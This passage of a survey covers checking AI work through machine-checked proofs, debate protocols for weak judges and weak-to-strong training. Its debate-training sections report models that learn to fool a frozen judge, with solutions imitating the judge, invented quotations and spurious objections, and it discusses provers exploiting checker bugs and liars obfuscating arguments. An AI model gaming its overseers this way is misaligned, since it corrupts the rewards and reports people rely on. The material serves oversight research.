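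That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove the false version. An error that makes the statement too easy is worse. Suppose the author excluded 0 but also required c to be smaller than a. Then cⁿ is smaller than aⁿ, the theorem takes a few lines to prove, and the kernel accepts the proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the accompanying Lean theorem is one of the paper's corollaries.

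Reading a theorem's statement can itself be a large job. The company Axiom published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof exists, because if a group were missing from the list, the theorem would be false and have no proof. This wouldn't catch a definition so loose that it let too many groups onto the list.

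An author could also add the desired conclusion as an axiom and "prove" it in one line, so Lean has a command that lists every axiom a proof uses. A tool called Comparator checks a submitted proof against a separate file containing the agreed statement, and allows only the axioms on a given list. The reader still has to take those axioms on trust. Similarly, the PA+3 agent could check every line of a PA+4 proof but not the assumption behind it.

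Finally, the kernel may have a bug. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix within an hour, according to their account in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug worked even against Comparator, according to release notes from Lean (2026).

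A second kernel called nanoda didn't share the bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit one flaw in Lean's kernel and a different one in nanoda. Extra checkers therefore protect very well against accidents, since a proof written in good faith is unlikely to hit two unrelated bugs, but less well against a capable prover that looks for them. Researchers can also verify the checker itself. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a kernel written in Lean, with proofs that parts of it are correct, and that work exposed an earlier soundness bug. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if Lean's rules are consistent, Lean can't prove that they are.

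### The existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed this type of theory in 1954, and physicists came to rely on the quantum version without a proof that it was mathematically well defined. Jaffe and Witten set out the Millennium Prize problem in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*. The prize requires a proof that the theory exists and has a "mass gap", a minimum energy for anything other than empty space. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a Lean proof that the pure theory, which leaves out matter such as quarks, exists in four dimensions.

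Before making the proof public, OpenAI had a committee of five outside experts, including Arthur Jaffe, review it. They wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem it proves is the one OpenAI announced. They compared the theorem's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version with the informal one.

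OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

A valid theorem could fall short in this way if it showed only that some theory satisfies a list of axioms for quantum field theory. Mathematicians have more than one such list, and Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, used Lean to check that the free bosonic theory in four dimensions satisfies one of them. Particles in a free theory never interact, so a theorem of this kind would be true even in a world without forces. Jaffe and Witten therefore also ask that the theory's fields correspond to those of Yang–Mills theory, and that its behaviour at short distances agree with physicists' calculations.

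The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Lean records which lemmas a proof uses but not who first thought of them, so only people who knew the field could notice the omission. In practice the result changes little for physicists who already used the theory, except that they now know the object they were calculating with exists.

The review caused a dispute because the committee had withheld the proof materials while it worked. The committee still thought a short hold was useful, but decided that the physics community should set the policy. On 25 November it released all its remaining material from OpenAI and marked each item as unassessed.

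### An attack on structured lattices

Lattice cryptography hides secrets in high-dimensional grids that are very hard to navigate without a key. It is the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Both use structured lattices, whose regular pattern makes the systems more efficient but may give attackers something to exploit.

In November 2026, Anthropic published machine-checked results on lattices, including a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. The algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it eventually outgrows every fixed power of the problem's size but grows far more slowly than an exponential. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes as a newly formed panel of 21 experts, assessed the results.

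The theorem doesn't settle whether anyone can break the standards. With a fixed number of structured components, each of size *n*, the running time is *n*^(*c* log *n*) for some constant *c*. The standards use *n* = 256, so with base-2 logarithms the formula gives 2^64 steps if *c* is 1 and 2^1,280 if *c* is 20. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security by adding components while keeping *n* at 256, so how the running time grows with *n* isn't what their users most need to know.

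CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the two standards. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are still far beyond practical reach. The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate its cost, so its conclusion relied partly on AI work that had not been formally proved.

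CIRG expects the attack to improve and doesn't know whether the improvements will matter for the standards. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum systems, choose the highest security level they can support, and make individual schemes easy to replace. Anthropic still considers both standards among the strongest available, but is less confident in the long-term security of structured lattices.

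Anthropic also reported finding no better attack on unstructured lattices. No kernel can check such a report, because a failed search doesn't produce a proof. The report is informative only if the searcher tried hard and would have disclosed a success. The panel asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. This would help outsiders judge at least how hard the companies tried.

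The panel's only comment on credit was that Anthropic's attack differs from recent classical attacks on structured lattices, which use OpenAI's refutation of a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### Security proofs for 123 software libraries

Programmers often test software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can find bugs but can't show that there are none, because there are too many possible inputs to try. The number of possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits.

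Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that replaced such tests with proofs for 123 open-source libraries. For comparison, verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took people 20 person-years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains the procedure:

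1. Software converts an existing fuzz test into a formal specification: the compiled test program must not fail on any input up to 64 megabytes.
2. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.
3. If the claim is false, the attempt can reveal why. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.
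4. Rocq checks the finished proof.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 test programs and guarantee that each exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

Starting from existing tests makes the prover less likely to choose a statement that is convenient to prove. But people still have to judge whether the tests use the library as real programs do. The proof doesn't cover an application that calls the library's functions in a different order from the tests. A function that returns the wrong answer without crashing can satisfy the specification.

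The proofs assume that a mathematical model of RISC-V processors and Linux is accurate. They cover compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, but they don't apply to the same program compiled for another type of processor. Most ordinary computers and servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof to cover a complete x86 program of a common type running on Linux.

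Proving a stronger property can still leave gaps. A presentation by Lean (2026) describes how an AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. A program that copied its input without compressing it would satisfy the same theorem. The theorem also covers only files the compressor made, whereas an attacker would send a file it could never have made. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technique but notes that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

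### Claims without formal statements and proofs without readers

Most of what people ask of an AI system can't be stated formally, just as a lawyer's approval of a clause can't be written as a polynomial. People can formalise parts of a claim like "this treatment plan suits the patient", such as a limit on the total dose, but the proof then covers only those parts.

A person can accept a proof without understanding it when the theorem has a formal statement. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old problem about the distribution of prime numbers, has 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second, day and night. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accepted the proof.

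Some mathematicians now prefer not to read AI proofs. In a post quoted by skybrian, one describes receiving a 12-page AI-written counterexample in July 2026 and refusing to look at it until the sender had it formalised. Four hours later, an AI had produced 1,076 lines of Lean, which the mathematician scanned mainly to check that the code wouldn't delete any files.

An older objection to machine proofs is that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have read it, retold it and used it in other work. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made this argument in the 1970s, and Gavran's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) returns to it now that engineers are adopting verification. A kernel finds invalid steps better than any reader does. It doesn't check whether a definition is odd or whether an idea came from someone else, and the Yang–Mills committee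 contributed those checks.

Checking a proof also takes hardware. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores. A more suspicious checker would want to use a machine that the prover didn't control.

A stronger prover can write longer proofs without making the statement harder to read. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines, however long a proof of it might be. The human part of the check, reading the statement, becomes much harder when the prover also supplies new definitions, because the reader has to understand them to know what the kernel has accepted.

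## Two strong debaters before a weaker judge

A proof assistant can check only claims that someone has stated formally. For other claims, a weak judge can get help from a second strong system that benefits from exposing the first one's errors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human reads the exchange and picks the winner. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning. Neither agent has to defend a false answer, since both may give the same one.

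The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Bob only has to find one false point in Alice's argument that the judge can recognise as false. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge never has to compare every destination in the world. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

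### Narrowing a false count to one number

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below a very large number. In a small version, Alice claims there are 12 primes below 32, when there are 11. In each round she splits the disputed range in half and states a count for each half. The two counts must add up to her previous claim. Bob then picks the half he disputes.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the halves | Half that Bob disputes |
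|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 31 | 12 | 11 | 6 and 6 | 16 to 31 |
| 16 to 31 | 6 | 5 | 3 and 3 | 24 to 31 |
| 24 to 31 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 24 to 27 |
| 24 to 27 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 24 to 25 |
| 24 to 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 25 |

Alice now has to maintain that 25 is prime. The judge divides it by 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have put her false count elsewhere, but if a total is wrong, the count for at least one of its halves must be wrong too. If she had given the correct total from the start, Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

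The same debate over all numbers of up to 100 digits takes about 333 rounds. The judge still does only one addition per round and tests a single number at the end. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take on the order of 10^50 steps.

"AI Safety via Debate" proved that if two debaters, Alice and Bob, play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE, the same class that a single prover can handle. Every such question can be restated as whether Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another statement, and so on, until the judge accepts. Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. With no reply from Bob, the judge could settle only questions whose answers are easy to check, and each further exchange extends that range.

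Sumcheck requires every step of a computation to be written in mathematical form, but a debate can end with a question that a person answers. Irving and colleagues still call the theorem an analogy, because no real system plays optimally on every question in PSPACE.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob wins the prime-counting debate because he knows which half is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes described what happens when a debater doesn't know which part of an argument is wrong, which researchers now call the obfuscated-arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a factoring example.

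Alice and Bob are debating whether a number like RSA-896 is prime, at a time when nobody has found its factors. Alice claims that it is, meaning that nothing from 2 up to its square root divides it. She splits that range in half and claims that neither half contains a divisor. Bob knows that she is wrong because the fast Miller–Rabin test shows that the number isn't prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, so neither he nor Alice knows which half contains a divisor. If Bob guesses a half in every round, his chance of ending at the divisor is about 1 in 10^135.

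The judge can't side with Bob just because he says there is a flaw somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. In this example an honest Bob could show the judge the Miller–Rabin test instead, but other false arguments may have no such rebuttal. The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem only by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments also arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

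### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, wanted the honest side to win with a feasible amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Their simplest protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out her entire argument, in steps small enough for a person to check.
2. Bob names one step that he considers wrong.
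3. The judge checks that step, reading only the earlier parts it depends on.

Bob can find any error by redoing the argument from the beginning. Alice can't hide a flaw in a search that is too long for him to check, because she would have to write the search out herself. To show by trial division that RSA-896 is prime, for example, she would need more lines than anyone could write.

People don't always agree, so the researchers also treat human judgement as a probability. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and wants to exclude one as badly flawed. The protocol then works as follows:

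1. Alice states the probability that a person would call the study flawed, say 3/4.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number. The two numbers together decide, with probability 3/4, that the review treats the study as flawed. Neither debater can choose the outcome alone.
3. If Bob disputes the 3/4, the debate stops and the judge asks many people. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.
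4. If Bob never objects, the review continues to its conclusion, and that conclusion stands.

Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long review. The theorem therefore assumes stability, meaning that if no human answer changes in probability by more than ε, the probability of the final result changes by less than *K*ε for some fixed *K*. In the worst case, *K* grows in proportion to the number of steps.

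The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one objection takes about 20 million judgements even when *K* is 1.

The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises this probability. The guarantee covers every question and every opponent, so an honest debater doesn't need to know how the other will play. However, it requires Alice to be able to write out a complete argument that people could check. A system might reach a correct answer without having such an argument of manageable length.

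### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice again splits claims into parts, so she doesn't have to write everything out. Bob now only estimates how likely each part is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into subclaims.
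3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice gains if they imply that his earlier figure was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. At the last level, a person judges the subclaim directly, and Alice gains or loses according to how Bob's probability compares with the verdict.

Suppose Alice gives an obfuscated argument with 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only one percentage point. If she obfuscates again in the same way, the error shrinks to a hundredth of a percentage point. She gains almost nothing, and Bob can keep saying that her main claim is false.

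A dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a true claim. If a conclusion needs all 100 subclaims to hold, he can deny it by claiming that each has a 1% chance of being false. An honest Alice can therefore be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims make the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε. For a conclusion that needs all 100 subclaims, ρ is 100. For a majority verdict that two-thirds of the evidence supports, ρ is only 4. The stakes also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that Alice's gain when she catches Bob outweighs her earlier losses.

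Alice may lose even with a correct answer if she can't answer all her own subclaims or has no stable argument. But instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because the limit on what she can gain holds whether or not her argument is stable. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to avoid rewarding false ones.

The guarantee holds at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best reply. If her arguments are stable and she can answer her subclaims on nearly all questions, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is a small error allowance. This is an average over many questions, so a wrong answer to any particular one may still go undetected.

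Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's and requires more computation than hers. Part of the extra computation grows as 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob's strategy using the true answers, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists but not that training will find him. The researchers suggest updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

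Their first preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

### Picking a subclaim at random

Those three researchers and Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, set out its steps:

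1. Alice answers the question, splits it into subclaims and says which of them are true. Her answers must support her main claim under a rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with higher probabilities for those that matter more.
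4. They repeat this for *d* levels, and a person judges the last subclaim.

To calculate the sensitivity, ρ, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. Complexity theorists call it fractional block sensitivity, and it is the same quantity as the stability number in prover-estimator debate. If Alice's conclusion is wrong and Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

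Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a method, and lists 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have miscounted at least 17 of the 66. Bob can then pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding a false claim. He doesn't have to know which papers she miscounted, or even whether she miscounted any. If Alice lists only 50 papers, an error in any one of them would overturn the majority. Her argument then has a sensitivity of 50, and she loses because it is too sensitive to error.

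With a limit of 4 and three levels, Bob exposes a wrong answer with probability at least 1/64 per debate. About 190 debates raise this to 95%. Each debate needs one human judgement, while the full argument could contain 970,299 claims at the lowest level. An honest Alice never loses if she can answer her subclaims and has a suitable argument, so one loss is enough to reject her answer.

Random sampling doesn't help with the claim that RSA-896 is prime. Splitting the range in half gives each step a sensitivity of only 2, but reaching a single number takes about 450 levels, and 2^450 is more than 10^135. The rules therefore have to limit the depth of the debate as well as the sensitivity of each step. Mathematical proofs pose the same difficulty, since one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested requiring Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument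 and debating the rest.

In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, so neither has to adapt to the other. The guarantee also applies to each question separately. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol that can only ask people for verdicts, without examining how they reach them, can do substantially better. For an argument with three levels and a sensitivity of 4 at every step, Bob and the judge together need at least 58 verdicts to be right 95% of the time.

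### When one debater is stronger

Irving and colleagues assumed the debaters would be about equally able, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. In the prime-counting debate, suppose Bob can count primes only in ranges up to 1/1,024 the size of the original. He has to guess in the first ten rounds, and his chance of still facing a false claim after that may be as low as 1 in 1,024. If the remaining claim is true, Alice can answer truthfully and win.

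Their remedy was to train one model to play both sides. They also suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. This would make deliberate lies easy to detect, though not necessarily to refute.

The later protocols ask different things of an honest Bob facing a dishonest Alice:

| Protocol | What Bob needs | What Alice gains from being much stronger |
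|---|---|---|
| Original debate | To know which subclaim is false | She can choose subclaims he can't assess |
| Doubly efficient debate | Time to check the written argument, and accurate predictions of human judgement | Nothing |
| Prover-estimator debate | More computation than Alice | The guarantee lapses if he can't keep up |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | To calculate the sensitivity and pick at random | Nothing |

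If the honest debater is the stronger one, the gap in strength does no harm. Under each protocol's assumptions, a truthful Alice can defend her position against any Bob, however powerful.

The "nothing" entries in two rows of the table hold only if the judge gets the final small question right, at least on average. A strong liar could steer the debate towards questions that people reliably get wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left this problem open in 2023. Using the same model for both roles doesn't guarantee a balanced contest, because the critic's role may be easier to exploit than the solver's.

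### Judges who see only part of the evidence

The theorems assume the judge is competent on small questions and show what the best possible debaters could achieve. Most experiments instead use whatever debaters are available, let them write freely for a few rounds, and measure how often the judge is wrong. The text experiments below don't break claims down to a single checkable step, so they don't test whether the newer protocols prevent obfuscation.

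The experiment closest to optimal play is a game in the 2018 proposal. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier, which served as the judge, to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4%. Two players, one honest and one lying, then saw the whole image, named different digits and took turns revealing three pixels each. They could choose which pixels to show but couldn't falsify them. A search program with full access to the judge picked their moves.

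The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a digit in advance. It won 74.4% of the time when the liar didn't have to name one and could win if the judge settled on any wrong digit. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and the honest player won 85.2% of the time when the liar had to name a digit and 59.7% when it didn't. Much of debate's advantage in this game therefore comes from making the liar commit to one digit.

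Researchers then tested debate on reading comprehension. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people didn't significantly help human judges. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when the debater was GPT-4. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate between language models helped when the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters against copies of themselves on the same kind of task, and their judge became more accurate.

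Hiding a story from the judge gives debaters an advantage in information rather than reasoning. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full. On these, debate showed smaller gains over consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. Consultancy is the usual baseline because comparing it with debate shows whether adding an opponent helps the judge. But some experiments forced the consultant to defend answers it wouldn't have chosen, which made debate look better.

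### A critic for a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both advantages by letting the judge see the whole problem and not assigning anyone a side to argue. A strong model proposed a solution, and a critic (the same model in another role) said whether it agreed. Both then spoke in two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution alone. In the answer-only condition, the judge saw only the problem and the solution.

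They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which ask for the rule behind a set of coloured grids. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge who approves everything can have high accuracy if most solutions are correct, but it gets a poor macro-F1. The last two columns give differences in macro-F1, in percentage points:

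| Strong model and judge | Task | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate minus consultancy | Critic's first verdict minus answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | −1.6 |
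| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | +2.3 |

The differences in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from chance. For the largest Qwen pair, the judge scored 66.1% with the answer only, 69.2% with consultancy and 83.3% with debate.

The gap in problem-solving ability between critic and judge doesn't predict whether the judge benefits. The gap is about 9 points for both the first Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair, yet only the Qwen judge improved. In all three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had little to gain from the critic.

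The judge also has to check what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues examined a sample of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of the verdicts under consultancy but only 31% under debate, where it mostly summarised the two speakers. All three successful judges did their own checking in at least 90% of the debate verdicts examined. The researchers regard their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

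When debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. For example, the critic might supply an input on which a program fails, and the judge could try it. In the Opus pair, however, the judge had been rejecting too many correct solutions, and the critic mostly corrected that. A second consultant didn't produce the same benefit on the programming problems, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

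Debate helped less when the judge was already better. With a simpler prompt, the Qwen judge did better under consultancy, and debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. When the researchers replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B itself, the lead fell to 3.3. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first verdict. Adding the speeches changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts in the successful pairs.

Human judges may use debates better than weak models do. Irving and colleagues worried early on that judges might believe whatever they already wanted to hear. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) addresses this worry with an experiment in which researchers recorded prior beliefs and had 507 people and several language models judge debates. Debate helped people revise mistaken beliefs, but it brought weaker models no comparable gain in most settings and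 sometimes made them less accurate.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, by Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), measured the gap between overseer and overseen system in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. A 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, the paper compared debate with the deception game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game. At a fixed gap, debate had the highest success rate for chains of oversight, in which each system supervises a somewhat stronger one. Success fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

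### Training against a frozen judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, and training puts more pressure on a judge than a single test does. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, assigned the rewards and didn't change during training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The trained model started slightly below that and soon passed it.

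In one version, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution. A third version skipped the judge and rewarded correct final answers:

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
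| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, a gain of two points, but its effect later in training matters more. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the judge's rewards kept rising, because the model was learning to fool the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of the model's solutions contained comments that imitated the judge. Accuracy stayed near its peak when there was a critic. This stability is valuable when nobody knows the right answers, because nobody can then tell when to stop training.

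The critic could also fool the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, even though solver and critic were the same model. A 150-word limit restored the balance but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will by default teach models to exploit the judge. They report that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

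Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. A single critique then protected the judge less well, but adding a rebuttal from the solver brought accuracy almost back to that of the ordinary judge with one critique. Elasky and colleagues had found rebuttals nearly useless, but they measured verdicts on untrained debaters and left open whether rebuttals help in training. During the debates, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the solver answered in capital letters.

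In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but it learned during training to ignore the instruction because correct solutions won more often. This is a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a goal a model acquired in earlier training.

They also examined whether the critic could learn to help the judge reach the truth. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could recognise the right verdict, but it often couldn't persuade the judge because the judge's decisions were too noisy or too hard to change.

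## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Debate is meant to improve a weak judge's verdicts before they are used for training. Researchers studying weak-to-strong generalization instead accept that a weak supervisor's labels will contain mistakes, and ask how far a strong model trained on those labels can surpass the supervisor.

### The 2023 experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as a stand-in for people who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. For each task they trained three models:

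1. They fine-tuned a small pre-trained model on correct answers. (Fine-tuning is further training for a particular task.) This model, the weak supervisor, then labelled new examples and got some of them wrong.
2. They fine-tuned a large pre-trained model, the strong student, on those labels, without showing it any correct answers.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score, called the ceiling, approximates the best the student could do.

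The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 74%, the PGR is 14/20, or 0.7. A student that scores the same as its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that scores lower has a negative PGR.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pre-train as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but the margin depended on the task:

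| Task | PGR | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Above 0.2 across the widest gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some narrow gaps | PGR falls |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR stays low |

Burns and colleagues got better results on the chess puzzles when they added two models of intermediate size between the weak model and the largest one, and trained each model on labels from the next smaller one. This helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on the preference task.

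A high PGR can partly reflect what the student could already do before training. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a supervisor with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 52.6% on science and common-sense questions. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 79.4% with no training, 86.0% after training on randomly chosen weak labels and 87.0% after training on correct answers. The trained student's PGR is 0.97, but the untrained student would already have a PGR of 0.78. The paper's own measure starts from the untrained student's score and shows that the weak labels recovered 87% of the improvement from training on correct answers.

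### Why a student can outdo its supervisor

Burns and colleagues argued that a weak supervisor's labels only have to indicate which part of the strong model's existing knowledge the task calls for, not teach it new abilities. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked.

In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) proved that a student can correct its supervisor's errors in a simplified model of image classification. Each image contains easy clues, hard clues or both. In a picture of a dog, the face might be an easy clue and the tail a hard one. The supervisor can use only easy clues, so it does no better than chance on pictures that show just a tail. But it labels most pictures with both clues correctly, and from these the student learns that a tail also means a dog. The student can then recognise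 dogs from their tails alone, including some that the supervisor mislabelled.

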